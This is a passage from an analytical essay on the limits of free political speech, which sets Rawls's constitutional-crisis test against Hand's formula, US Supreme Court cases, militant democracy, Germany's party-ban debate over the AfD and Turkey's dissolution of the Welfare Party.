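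That requirement caused trouble for the government during the Cold War because few if any Communist sympathisers were advocating imminent violence, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia points out. In 1948 federal prosecutors charged the leaders of the American Communist Party under the Smith Act, a 1940 law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government. Prosecutors accused them of conspiring to organise the party and to teach and advocate such an overthrow. After a nine-month trial, a jury convicted all eleven defendants, and all but one received five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

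In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four of the eight justices who took part, said that "clear and present danger" could not mean that the government must wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". He replaced the requirement of imminence with a test from Learned Hand, the judge who had written the appeals court's opinion. Under this test, courts ask whether the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability, justifies the invasion of free speech needed to avoid the danger. Vinson found enough danger in the party's discipline, uprisings abroad and tense relations with countries whose ideology the defendants shared. Most of that evidence concerned world events, and rather little of it showed what the defendants themselves could do.

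The last case concerned the far right. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, invited a television reporter to film a rally on a farm. The film showed twelve hooded figures, some armed, burning a cross and threatening Black people and Jews. Brandenburg said in a speech that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court continued to suppress white people, there might have to be some "revengeance". Ohio convicted him under its own criminal syndicalism law, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to between one and ten years in prison.

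In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously threw out the conviction and held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only when it is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. The justices overruled *Whitney* but left *Dennis* standing. In a footnote, they wrote that the Court had upheld the Smith Act because it took the law to embody the same principle, which is hard to reconcile with Vinson's remark about the putsch. Justice William O. Douglas agreed with the result but wanted to abandon the danger test. He wrote that the threats in these cases were "often loud but always puny" and that judges nervous about the status quo had made them seem serious.

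### Why revolutionaries must be heard

In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, a 1981 lecture later reprinted in *Political Liberalism*, Rawls approves of *Brandenburg* and asks what justifies it. He starts from American constitutional history rather than a definition of free speech. He thinks that history has settled three points: there is no crime of seditious libel (defaming the government), there are no prior restraints on the press except in special cases, and the law fully protects advocacy of revolutionary and subversive doctrines.

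These points support one another. A government that can prosecute people for defaming it hardly needs a censor, because editors will censor themselves. It can also easily treat a revolutionary pamphlet as a libel. Rawls follows the legal scholar Harry Kalven in holding that a society that makes seditious libel a crime is not free, whatever its other features. The United States passed such a law in 1798, but it was so resented that nobody revived the offence after the law lapsed in 1801.

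Of the three, the protection of revolutionary doctrine is the hardest to accept, because the law punishes someone who urges a crowd to commit arson but spares someone who urges it to overthrow the state. Rawls answers that people agree about arson but not about revolution. Even a fairly well-governed democracy has laws that are unjust, or that some groups find oppressive, and when people may resist is one of the deepest questions in politics. As Kalven observed, revolutionaries also give reasons rather than simply shouting "Revolt!", so a state that suppresses their advocacy suppresses discussion of those reasons too. If the police confiscate a pamphlet saying that workers should seize the mines because the courts always side with the owners, voters lose a claim about the courts that they could have checked.

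An author who has to leave out the call to action can't say how serious the injustice is, even if, as a prosecutor might reply, the author could publish everything else. For example, saying that the courts are bad enough to fight is a different charge from saying that they are bad enough to vote against, and the seriousness of the injustice may be the main thing in dispute. The majority in *Gitlow* drew roughly the prosecutor's line, since the New York law didn't cover abstract doctrine or academic essays.

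Rawls also disputes the majority's fear that speech could spark a revolution. He compares it to Thomas Hobbes's view that political order is always fragile. Rawls sides with John Locke, who thought people revolt only when they have suffered serious injustice for some time and see no other way to end it. If speech is free, people voice their grievances early, and a sensible government takes widespread talk of revolution as a warning that something needs to change. Rawls concludes that subversive advocacy alone cannot bring down a moderately well-governed democracy.

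The philosopher Vicente Medina doubts the psychology. In *Militant Intolerant People* (2010), he points out that the leaders of revolutionary and terrorist movements are often not the people who have suffered most, and that their beliefs about who is oppressed may be false. This is a fair correction to Locke, but it weakens Rawls's argument less than it seems to, because even a comfortable leader with false beliefs needs followers to overthrow a government, and they need some reason to join. Small groups can kill without many followers, as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo did in the 1995 Tokyo attack, which Medina cites. But police can arrest people for making nerve gas without deciding whether anyone may preach the sect's doctrine.

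Rawls's main complaint about the "clear and present danger" test is that it tolerates speakers only as long as they are harmless. Holmes took the idea from the law of attempts, which covers failed crimes and, on his account, ignores actions that had no real chance of doing harm. Rawls suspects that this is why Holmes upheld the sentence of Debs, a party leader in wartime, and voted to free Gitlow, whose manifesto he thought futile. Such a rule protects a pamphleteer with twelve readers but not a candidate with a million voters, whose views matter far more to an election.

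Political speech is often dangerous because political decisions are dangerous too. Rawls imagines a democracy that is in a military rivalry with an autocracy and is considering giving up its nuclear weapons in the hope that its rival will follow. Giving them up might be a disaster. Citizens need to discuss that danger, so it cannot be a reason to silence the people who recommend the policy.

### Hand's formula and a one-in-a-million chance

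Learned Hand was known as a defender of free speech. The law professor Zechariah Chafee (1920) dedicated *Freedom of Speech* to him for his courage during the war. Hand's 1917 opinion in a case about *The Masses*, a radical magazine, protected speech much better than his formula in *Dennis* did, and he apparently still preferred it in private, according to the University of Baltimore's *Dennis v. United States*. He may have thought the precedents left him no choice in *Dennis*.

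His formula can be written as an inequality. A restriction is justified when

P × L > B

where P is the probability that the evil will happen if the speech continues, L is the size of the loss if it does, and B is the burden of the restriction, including the free speech it destroys. Hand had used the same three letters in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, to decide whether its owner had been careless.

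The formula can protect speech quite well when the possible harm is limited. If a march has a 1% chance of starting a riot that would injure fifty people, P × L is half an injury, and few people would ban a march of thousands to prevent that. But the formula can fail to protect speech when L is enormous. Suppose a prosecutor says that a pamphlet calling for a general strike has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a war that kills all eight billion people on Earth. P × L is then 8,000 deaths, the same as if the pamphlet were certain to kill 8,000 people.

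Almost any restriction passes when weighed against a number like that. If each death takes away forty years of life, 8,000 deaths take away 320,000 years. Jailing eleven party leaders for five years each takes away 55. Counting only those years, the sentences would still pass if the chance of catastrophe were one in five billion. Nobody can tell a chance of one in a million from one in five billion by reading a pamphlet, so in practice the case depends on what the prosecutor can imagine.

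A defender of the formula can fairly object that the calculation should count only how much jailing the authors lowers the chance of war, which might be very little. If the chance fell from ten in ten million to nine in ten million, jailing them would save 800 expected lives instead of 8,000. Silencing people might also cause a catastrophe, for instance if one of them was the only person who had noticed that the government was drifting into war. These corrections are right, but they add more tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate, and the government that wants to jail the authors would choose the numbers.

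Vinson also said that even an attempt "doomed from the outset" was a sufficient evil for Congress to prevent, so the probability of success did not matter. But if P is the probability of an attempt, L has to be the damage done by an attempt, which may well fail. A court that multiplies the probability of an attempt by the damage from the destruction of the republic will get a very large but meaningless product.

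The prosecutor's argument fails because imminence is a separate condition, which must be met however large L is. The war in the example lies at the end of a long chain of events, and at every step other people can answer the pamphlet, vote against its supporters or settle the strike. Under Brandeis's rule, the prosecution therefore fails even if the chance of war is one in ten. *Brandenburg* also requires that the lawless action be likely, so a one-in-a-million chance is not enough even if the harm would come tomorrow.

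But someone who thinks like Hand does not need a separate requirement that the harm be imminent. Discussion may still prevent a harm that is ten years away, and they can account for that by lowering P, the probability of the harm. Rawls concedes that if the law aims to maximise the net sum of social advantages, insisting on imminence can look irrational, "sometimes even suicidal".

He therefore rejects the aim. The formula treats free speech as one advantage among others, to be given up whenever doing so raises the total, and the priority of liberty rules this out. Another reason, close to the one in his disarmament example, is that estimates of P and L in politics come out of public argument. Citizens judge how likely a general strike is to lead to war by hearing from people who think it is likely and people who think it isn't. A government that uses the formula to silence one side damages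 its only means of checking those estimates. These objections don't apply to using P × L > B to decide how securely to moor a barge, because no basic liberty is at stake there.

### The constitutional-crisis test

Rawls thinks even Brandeis leaves too much room for repression. Brandeis would allow restrictions needed to protect the state from destruction or from "serious injury, political, economic, or moral", and a government can say that most things it dislikes cause serious moral or economic injury. Rawls replaces these phrases with the constitutional-crisis test, which allows a government to restrict political speech only when free institutions cannot work or take the steps needed to preserve themselves.

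Rawls distinguishes a constitutional crisis from an emergency. A country whose capital is being bombed, even in a war that could destroy the state, has an emergency but not a constitutional crisis if parliament meets, the courts sit and voters can remove the government. He reasons that restricting political speech always suspends democracy in part, and that a people who give priority to liberty would suspend democracy only to save it. A well-designed constitution already has procedures for emergencies. Those in power cannot justify restricting political speech just by saying that the danger is grave and that they are dealing with it.

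Rawls adds two conditions. First, the restriction must prevent the loss of freedom of thought or other basic liberties. These include what he calls the fair value of the political liberties, which means that citizens of similar ability and motivation have roughly equal chances to influence politics, whatever their class. Second, restricting speech must be the only way to prevent that loss. Even a deep slump in production fails the first condition. A plot to seize the radio stations may meet the first condition, but it fails the second if the police can arrest the plotters.

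The first condition excludes less than it seems to, because conquest by a tyrant would also destroy the basic liberties. An emergency differs from a crisis mostly in that the institutions can still act. Suppose that armed men have surrounded parliament, no court can get its orders obeyed, and a broadcaster is directing the men from street to street. Legislators who could still reach the transmitter would have a case for cutting it off until the siege ended. Rawls would probably accept few cases much milder than this. He thinks that a country with a vigorous democratic tradition need never face such a crisis unless an outside power overwhelms it, and that for practical purposes free political speech there "would seem to be absolute".

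### The Civil War

Rawls claims that there has never been a time in American history when the government could rightly restrict subversive advocacy. His evidence is that the country held free elections in 1862–64, while it was fighting for its existence in the Civil War. If that was not a constitutional crisis, he argues, nothing before or since was. The elections support him. Lincoln's party lost seats in Congress in 1862, and the 1864 presidential election went ahead even though Lincoln privately expected that August to lose it. He said afterwards that if the rebellion could force the country to cancel an election, it could fairly claim to have conquered the country already.

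But the same government restricted speech, which Rawls does not discuss. Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine one's detention, and the army held thousands of civilians without an ordinary trial. Many were smugglers or suspected saboteurs, but some were held only for what they had said or written. In May 1863 soldiers arrested Clement Vallandigham, a former Democratic congressman from Ohio, for a speech that called the war wicked and unnecessary. A military commission ordered his imprisonment for the rest of the war, but Lincoln banished him to the Confederacy instead. In June General Ambrose Burnside sent troops to shut down the *Chicago Times*. In May 1864 Lincoln himself ordered the closure of two New York newspapers that had printed a forged presidential proclamation.

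Ohio's institutions were plainly working when the government acted against Vallandigham, which suggests that there was no constitutional crisis there. A federal judge heard and denied his petition for release. His party nominated him for governor, he campaigned from Canada, and the voters rejected him by about 100,000 votes. Lincoln revoked the order against the *Chicago Times* within days, and the Union survived after the paper resumed publication. In 1866 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ex parte Milligan* that military commissions could not try civilians where the ordinary courts were open, a test close to Rawls's criterion.

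Lincoln made a serious argument when he asked whether he must shoot a simple-minded soldier who deserts but leave alone the agitator who persuades him to. The constitution's survival depended on the army, and losing the war would have ended any early prospect of basic liberty for nearly four million enslaved people. So the evil he feared was of the special kind that Rawls requires. But the institutions could still act, and they had other means. The government could prosecute people who hid deserters, and Lincoln could answer Vallandigham in public, as he did in a widely reprinted letter. Holmes later upheld Debs's ten-year sentence on essentially the same argument that Lincoln had made about the agitator.

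Rawls's dates leave out the spring of 1861, which is a harder case for him. In April a mob in Baltimore attacked Union troops on their way to Washington, and Marylanders then burned railway bridges and cut telegraph wires. The capital was isolated for several days while Congress was out of session. If American institutions ever came close to being unable to preserve themselves, it was then. But soldiers reopened the route without closing newspapers. The army did not arrest a Baltimore editor and a number of Maryland legislators until September, after Congress had met and the capital was secure.

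Rawls's "never" is least convincing for the South. Federal courts had stopped working in the seceded states, and when Union troops took New Orleans in 1862, their general suppressed several of the city's newspapers. Free institutions could not operate there in any ordinary sense. His claim holds up well for the loyal states, but for occupied territory he would need either an exception or an argument he does not give.

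### Is the test consistent, and is it clear?

Medina finds three commitments in Rawls that seem to conflict. Rawls protects a broad right of subversive advocacy. He accepts *Brandenburg*, which lets the state punish speech that is intended and likely to cause imminent violence. He also says that the state may restrict political speech only in a constitutional crisis. A man who urges an armed crowd outside a jail to lynch a prisoner has not caused a constitutional crisis, so Rawls seems both to permit and to forbid punishing him.

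The best reply is that Rawls uses *Brandenburg* to separate protected from unprotected speech, and the crisis test to say when a government may suspend the protection. The speech of the man outside the jail is unprotected, so the police may arrest him even when there is no crisis. Someone who argues in a newspaper that lynching is justified is protected, and could lose that protection only in a crisis. This interpretation removes the contradiction, though Rawls does not spell it out and some of his sentences about "free political speech" suggest Medina's reading instead.

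Medina has a stronger point when he calls the notion of a constitutional crisis nebulous. Rawls admits that he has no systematic explanation of the difference between a crisis and an emergency, and appeals to the fact that we can often recognise it in historical cases. Judges also learn many distinctions from cases before anyone can define them. But Rawls gives only negative cases, which makes it hard to learn what a crisis is. He says that 1862–64 did not qualify, and neither did the conditions in which the Court decided *Schenck*, *Debs* and *Dennis*, but he never describes a crisis that did. The negative cases are still useful, because a judge can infer from them that neither a world war nor a disciplined party with foreign allies is enough, and most governments that want to silence their critics cannot point to a greater threat.

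Medina prefers the American practice of balancing free speech against other constitutional values, which he credits with bringing the country's democracy through every emergency from the Civil War to the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the country's survival does not show that balancing saved it. Debs and the Communist leaders went to prison under that practice, and Medina grants that some wartime restrictions look exaggerated or unnecessary with hindsight. He also mentions the judge Richard Posner, who favours weighing the costs and benefits of speech, including how soon and how serious the harm might be. Posner's method has some of the same trouble with very large harms as Hand's.

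### Too late, or always too late already

A more worrying objection is that by the time a crisis meets the test, it is too late to do anything about it. Medina argues that letting extremists bring on a constitutional crisis before acting against them may be suicidal. He cites Germany's Weimar Republic and the Second Spanish Republic, where extremists of the right and left spoke freely, competed for power and helped to destroy the constitution. Also, if free institutions cannot operate, there may be no legislature to pass the restriction and no court to review it, so the decision falls to whoever commands the soldiers.

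Part of the answer is that the test covers only speech. Long before any crisis, a government can disband private armies, prosecute conspirators, guard polling stations and dismiss officers who take orders from a party. Weimar prosecuted Hitler after his failed putsch of 1923 and convicted him of treason, but he served about nine months of a five-year sentence. Most German states then banned him from speaking in public for some years, so the republic did not fail simply because it let him talk. Medina notes that Rawls puts more weight on the traditional elites' lack of support for the republic.

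Emergency powers over speech can also end up with the people they are meant to stop. In February 1933, four weeks after Hitler became chancellor, his government used the emergency article of the Weimar constitution to suspend freedom of speech and of the press. An earlier or looser test would not have prevented that, and might have given him more precedents to cite. But this does not fully answer Medina, because a movement could persuade a majority to abolish elections without committing crimes or needing a private army. Rawls's test would allow nothing but argument against it until very late.

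Herbert Marcuse, a German-born philosopher who had fled the Nazis, drew a far more radical conclusion in his 1965 essay "Repressive Tolerance". He agreed that only extreme danger to the whole society could justify suspending free speech and assembly, but maintained that society was already in such danger and that this had become its normal condition. He argued that humanity might have avoided Auschwitz and a world war if democrats had withdrawn toleration when the future Nazi leaders began their campaign. He wanted to withdraw toleration from movements that promoted aggression, armament or racial and religious discrimination, and from those that opposed extending public services, social security and medical care.

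Brandeis's remedy of more speech assumes that people can hear the other side and judge it. Marcuse thought discussion could not meet the danger because concentrated media and a lifetime of conditioning had already determined what most people could take seriously. Equal toleration of all opinions therefore favoured the established ones in practice. Rawls accepts part of this argument, since he worries that wealth gives some citizens far more influence than others, but he would address that inequality through rules on political spending, without restricting the content of speech.

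Marcuse's remedy fails the test that he seems to accept. Measures that suspend democracy to protect it must be temporary, and he gives no condition under which his would end. Citizens who disagree about medical care could not all accept his evidence that opposing it puts society in extreme danger. He also misjudged how closed American debate was. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, the year his essay appeared, after a minority with little money had spent a decade marching, preaching and going to jail to change the majority's mind. If the federal government had adopted his principle that year, its officials would have chosen the targets. They had more experience prosecuting Marxists than opponents of social security, so they might have used the principle against the left.

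## Party bans in Germany and Turkey

Rawls's constitutional-crisis test forbids restricting political speech while free institutions can still act. Germany's constitution, by contrast, lets a court dissolve an entire party even while parliament, the press and elections are functioning normally. The people who wrote it in 1948 and 1949 had lived through the collapse of the Weimar Republic, and the debate over party bans is still partly about why that republic fell.

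### Weimar and the case for militant democracy

The Nazi party won 2.6% of the vote in May 1928, 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932. Its share doubled about every ten months between the first two elections, which left its voters little time to develop the loyalty to free institutions that Rawls hoped for. The party never won a majority in a free election. President Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor in January 1933 on the advice of conservatives who expected to control him. In March, with the Communist members under arrest or in hiding, parliament voted 444 to 94 to let the cabinet make laws without it.

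Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer, lost his post in Munich that year and emigrated to the United States. There he published a two-part article that coined the term "militant democracy", according to *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy* (Ginsburg and Huq, 2018). In the first part, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), he warned that fascism had grown from an isolated incident in a few countries into a universal movement. He thought it was more a technique for taking power than a set of ideas, so he did not expect argument to defeat it. He called democracy's own machinery "the Trojan horse by which the enemy enters the city", because fascists stood for parliament, printed newspapers and held marches under the protection of constitutions they meant to destroy.

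Loewenstein wanted democracies to ban subversive parties, private militias and political uniforms, to keep extremists out of the army and civil service, and to limit freedom of speech and assembly where necessary. His first example in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937) was Finland, a new state with no experience of self-government and with radicals on both left and right. In 1932 the Finnish government ended an armed rising by the far-right Lapua movement and dissolved the movement, and Finnish democracy survived.

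Estonia used similar methods with a worse result. In March 1934 its head of government, Konstantin Päts, declared an emergency, arrested the leaders of a far-right veterans' league that seemed likely to win the coming elections, and banned the league. He then called off the elections, and about a year later he banned the other parties as well. Loewenstein was not especially worried that governments might misuse emergency powers in this way. He ended his article by calling for "disciplined" or even "authoritarian" democracy. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, understandably finds in Loewenstein's theory a form of conservatism that can itself damage democracy.

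The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen had taken the opposite view in 1932, before the Weimar Republic fell. He wrote that a democracy that defends itself against the will of the majority has already stopped being a democracy, and that its friends must stay true to their flag even when the ship is sinking. His position is consistent, but it does not quite apply to the Nazis, who never had a majority on their own. It applies better to the summer of 1932, when Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats in parliament.

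Rawls explains the Weimar Republic's collapse differently. In his introduction to the 1996 paperback of *Political Liberalism*, he writes that one cause was that none of Germany's traditional elites supported the constitution or would cooperate to make it work. They no longer believed a decent parliamentary government was possible.

The history of those years mostly supports his view, because Weimar already had many of the legal powers Loewenstein recommended, and the same prosecutors and chancellor would have been responsible for enforcing any stronger laws. The authorities banned the Nazi party after its 1923 putsch, then let it re-form in 1925. In 1930 officials in Prussia's interior ministry drew up a case for treating the party as a treasonable conspiracy, but the national prosecutor did not pursue it. In April 1932 the government banned the party's private army, and in June a new chancellor,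 Franz von Papen, lifted the ban. In July he used emergency powers to depose the elected government of Prussia, which had been one of the Nazis' firmest opponents.

Giovanni Capoccia's *Defending Democracy* (2005), a comparison of European democracies between the wars, supports Rawls with evidence from democracies that survived. Capoccia found that they survived where mainstream politicians, above all the conservatives closest to the extremists, united against the threat. When the Belgian fascist Léon Degrelle stood in a Brussels by-election in 1937, all the main parties from the Catholics to the Communists backed the prime minister, who beat him by about four to one. In Finland, a conservative president told the Lapua rebels over the radio to go home. Capoccia also found that the surviving democracies used repression, so Loewenstein was not entirely wrong. His measures seem to work when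 the people carrying them out want the constitution to last.

### From hostile aims to a chance of success

Article 21 of Germany's Basic Law, its constitution since 1949, declares a party unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' conduct show that it seeks to impair or abolish the "free democratic basic order" or endanger the country's existence. Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) explains that only the federal government or either chamber of parliament (the Bundestag or the Bundesrat, which represents the states) can apply for a ban, and only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one. A minister therefore cannot ban a rival party by decree. Six of the eight judges hearing the case must agree to a ban. The court has banned two parties in 75 years, both in the 1950s.

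The first was the Socialist Reich Party, founded by former Nazis, which won 11% of the vote in the state of Lower Saxony in 1951. The court banned it in October 1952, eleven months after the government applied for a ban. It found that the party resembled Hitler's in its ideas, organisation and leading members. It also said that Article 21 protects a system that excludes arbitrary rule and includes human rights, the separation of powers, independent courts, several parties with equal chances, and a right to oppose the government.

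The case against the Communist Party took almost five years. By the time the court banned it, in August 1956, the party had fallen to 2.2% of the national vote and lost all its seats in the Bundestag. The judges ruled that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future, provided it took a combative, aggressive attitude towards the constitution. The legal scholar Alexander von Brünneck estimated that West German prosecutors investigated about 125,000 people for Communist activity between 1951 and 1968, and that courts convicted 6,000 to 7,000.

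In January 2017 the court ruled that a party can be banned only if there are concrete and weighty signs that it could at least possibly succeed, expressly abandoning its contrary view of 1956. The case concerned the National Democratic Party (NPD), a neo-Nazi party. An earlier attempt to ban it had failed in 2003 because the intelligence services had informants among its leaders, so it was unclear how much of the state's evidence came from its own agents. This time the judges found that the NPD wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, that this aim violated human dignity, and that the party was working towards it methodically. They still refused to ban it because they found no such signs that it could succeed. The NPD had won 1.3% at the 2013 national election and had no seats in any state parliament.

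The judges also pointed out that parliament could create a milder penalty. Parliament did so within months, amending Article 21 to let the court cut off state funding from parties with unconstitutional aims, whatever their chances of achieving them. In January 2024 the court stripped the NPD, by then called Die Heimat, of state funding for six years.

The 2017 ruling is much closer to Rawls's view than the 1956 ruling is. Like Rawls, the 2017 judges held that intolerance alone does not justify suppression and asked what the intolerant could actually do.

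The German court and Rawls differ on how much danger justifies a restriction. The court treats a ban as a preventive measure, so it requires only a possibility that the party will succeed, not a concrete danger. It could ban a party hostile to the constitution that has 12% support and might plausibly enter a governing coalition in ten years. Citizens following Rawls's toleration rule would probably have to wait, because they would need good reason to believe that free institutions were already in danger.

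Rawls's constitutional-crisis test would make both countries wait far longer before banning a party. He wrote the test for political speech, and one could argue that a party ban is a different kind of restriction, since former members may still publish their opinions. This distinction does not seem to help defenders of bans much. It would be strange to protect a party's leaflets more strictly than the party itself, since a ban in Germany ends the party's campaigns, takes away its seats, allows the state to confiscate its property and forbids anyone to found a substitute.

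### The dispute over the AfD

The NPD had plainly hostile aims but no prospect of achieving them. The Alternative for Germany (AfD) clearly has a chance of success, but whether its aims are hostile is disputed. The party began in 2013 by opposing the euro and later moved to the far right. It won 20.8% of the vote in the national election of February 2025, and by June 2026 it was the most popular party, with up to 29% in some polls, according to DW's *German lawyers* (2026).

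In May 2025 Germany's domestic intelligence service raised its classification of the AfD from a suspected case to "confirmed right-wing extremist". It judged that the party as a whole was extremist and disregarded human dignity. The label widens the agency's surveillance powers and would probably serve as evidence in a ban case, but it does not itself ban the party. The AfD challenged the classification in court.

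On 26 February 2026 an administrative court in Cologne ordered the agency to stop using the label until the court reaches a final judgment. Shelton and Hallam (2026) report in *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD* that the judges found signs of potentially unconstitutional positions in the party, including demands to ban minarets and the Muslim call to prayer. But on a summary examination they could not establish that such positions dominated the party. The agency went back to treating the party as a suspected case, the second of three levels. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, the main hearing is to begin on 10 March 2027.

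The AfD's lawyer, Ralf Höcker, said that the order took a ban "off the table", arguing that a few crazed members are not enough to outlaw a party. This overstates the effect of a provisional order about an intelligence label. But he has a point about the burden of proof, because if the agency's evidence is too thin to justify the label, it is hard to see how the same evidence could justify dissolving the party.

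Supporters of a ban have since produced more evidence. In a legal opinion published in June 2026, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil-rights organisation, called the AfD "demonstrably unconstitutional" and said a ban was likely to succeed. Its researchers spent a year examining the party's public record, including 2.9 million social media posts, 77,000 parliamentary documents and 55,000 press releases. Their two main arguments are that the AfD has a racial idea of who is German and intends to put it into practice, creating different classes of people, and that it wants to suppress its opponents. Its co-leader Alice Weidel promised in 2019 to personally make sure that Angela Merkel ended up in court, and a colleague made similar threats against Merkel and her successor in 2022. Bijan Moini, who led the project, argues that such threats punish elected politicians for decisions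 they were entitled to make, on matters like migration and the pandemic.

The argument about citizenship looks stronger than the one about prosecutions. Politicians in many democracies threaten to jail their rivals and then do nothing, and independent courts would still have to convict. If a party would treat some citizens as lesser Germans because of their descent, it rejects equal liberty directly, and the court found the same fault in the NPD. That leaves the question the Cologne judges raised, whether the party holds this position or only some people in it do. Weidel dismissed the opinion as far-fetched because an AI system, Claude Opus, had been used to analyse some statements. The GFF says that a person checked the results, and the statements are public, so anyone who doubts a quotation can look it up. In this respect the opinion satisfies Rawls's public-evidence requirement better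 than a secret intelligence file could.

The dispute became more urgent in September 2026, when the AfD won 43.8% in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt, as *Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026) reports. It has 39 seats in the state parliament, three short of what it needs to elect its candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, as the first state premier from the far right. On 7 December, the day before the vote, the other parties were still looking for a candidate they could all support, according to The Straits Times' *German parties hunt for consensus candidate to block AfD's Siegmund* (2026). The ballot for premier is secret, and in October the AfD's candidate for speaker received 48 votes, at least nine of them from members of other parties.

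Several state governments have moved towards a ban application since the election, though none has got very far. *Sieben Länderchefs wollen Bund-Länder-AG für AfD-Verbotsprüfung* (2026) reported in September that seven state premiers from the conservative CDU and the Social Democrats (SPD) were willing in principle to form a joint working group on the party's constitutionality. In November, the Lausitzer Rundschau's *Parteien* (2026) noted that Hendrik Wüst, a conservative who wants at least a review, had taken over the yearly presidency of the Bundesrat. SPD ministers pressed the case before the interior ministers met in Hamburg in early December, but the proposal was not on the official agenda and the meeting ended without a decision. Its chairman, Andy Grote of the SPD, still thinks a review is necessary because the AfD "forces us into this procedure" (quoted in Knauth, *Hamburg*, 2026).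 Weidel herself expects an application in 2027, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *„Sie werden es probieren“* (2026).

Some opponents of a ban do not support the AfD. In n-tv's *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte* (2026), Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called the idea politically very unwise and said it had no chance. The federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, says the other parties must make the AfD disappear by governing well, not by banning it. When the Bundestag last debated an application for a ban, in January 2025, only 124 of its 733 members supported it. A May 2026 poll cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* found that 47% of voters opposed a ban, 38% favoured one and 15% were undecided.

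Officials have prepared for an AfD state government with measures that restrict no one's liberty. The interior ministers gave up their unanimity rule, so 13 of the 16 states can now outvote a minister who blocks everything. The Bundestag passed a bill that would let the intelligence services share less information with a state if cooperation seriously threatened vital security interests. Some politicians have also discussed federal coercion, a power to make a state obey federal law. *Nach AfD-Sieg in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026) reports that this power has never been used under the Basic Law. The precedent from before the Basic Law is Papen's removal of the Prussian government in 1932, which is a good reason to define carefully what a state must have done before the federal government may intervene.

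By Rawls's standards, the case for a ban is incomplete. Under the toleration rule, supporters of a ban would have to show unconvinced citizens that the party as a whole rejects equal liberty and that it endangers free institutions. Supporters have a serious argument on both points. But their case would fail the constitutional-crisis test, because Germany's courts have just ruled against the government and the government has complied.

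### The Welfare Party in Turkey

Turkey's Constitutional Court has dissolved a party that had led a government. The Welfare Party (*Refah Partisi*), an Islamist party under Necmettin Erbakan, came first in the general election of December 1995 with about 22% of the vote. Erbakan became prime minister in June 1996 in coalition with a secular conservative party, and his party took about 35% in local elections that November. The following February the army's commanders gave him a list of demands to curb religious activity, and he resigned in June 1997. By then a prosecutor had applied to dissolve the party. The court dissolved it in January 1998, ruling that the party had become a centre of activities against secularism, and barred Erbakan and several colleagues from party politics for five years.

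The Welfare Party's official programme contained nothing against the constitution, so the case rested on what its leaders had said and done. Erbakan had proposed letting each religious community live under its own legal system. In 1994 he told his members of parliament that a "just order" was coming and that the only question was whether it would come peacefully or with bloodshed. Others in the party had called for Islamic law or talked of holy war. The party answered that it had governed for a year without proposing any such law and had expelled some of these speakers, but the expulsions came only after the prosecutor had gone to court.

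The European Court of Human Rights upheld the dissolution by four votes to three in 2001, and unanimously in the Grand Chamber's judgment of February 2003, *Refah Partisi (the Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey*. The judges asked whether there was plausible evidence of a sufficiently imminent risk to democracy, whether the party was responsible for its leaders' words and acts, and whether these gave a clear picture of a society incompatible with democracy, and they answered yes to all three. They thought the party's plan for separate legal systems would make people's rights depend on their religion, and that this plan, together with a real chance of governing alone, made the party dangerous enough to dissolve. They wrote that a state could not be required to wait until such a party had seized power and begun to carry out its policy.

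That principle is sensible, because a rule that allowed citizens to act only after the last free election would protect nobody. Its application to the Welfare Party is less convincing. To show the party's growing influence, the court cited a January 1997 poll that put its support at 38% in an immediate election and forecast 67% in one about four years later. That left a good deal of time for argument, as Brandeis would have pointed out, and the party's coalition partner, the president and the Constitutional Court could all have blocked a law introducing separate legal systems in the meantime. The generals, by contrast, had already forced an elected government from office in 1997.

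The movement survived the ban. Erbakan's followers had already founded the Virtue Party, which the Constitutional Court dissolved in 2001. Younger Virtue politicians, led by the former Welfare mayor of Istanbul, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then founded the Justice and Development Party, or AKP. In November 2002 it won 34% of the vote and nearly two-thirds of the seats, because most other parties fell below the 10% threshold. The AKP had been governing alone for three months when the judges in Strasbourg ruled that Turkey had been entitled to stop the Welfare Party from taking power alone.

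In its first years the AKP dropped the demand for Islamic law, sought to join the European Union and passed liberal reforms. In 2008 the Constitutional Court came within one vote of dissolving the party and halved its state funding instead. From about 2013 Erdoğan's government jailed journalists and opponents, and after a failed coup in 2016 it dismissed thousands of judges. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, has classed Turkey as "not free" since 2018.

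Defenders and critics of party bans can both use this story. A defender may say that the bans of 1998 and 2001 led the movement to moderate, and that the court was wrong to spare the AKP in 2008. A critic may reply that the bans led Erdoğan to take control of the courts before judges could ban him again. Neither can show what would have happened otherwise. The prosecutors do seem to have misjudged the danger. They feared Islamic law, but the damage came through control of the judges, the press and the police, which a leader of any creed could have sought.

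### What bans achieve

Governments do not choose at random which parties to ban, so the evidence on the effects of bans is weak. The Socialist Reich Party disappeared after it was banned in 1952, and the strongest far-right party won 1.1% at the next national election. But the West German economy was booming and the governing conservatives were winning over former Nazis, which may also explain the far right's weakness. The Communist Party had already been shrinking for years before it was banned in 1956.

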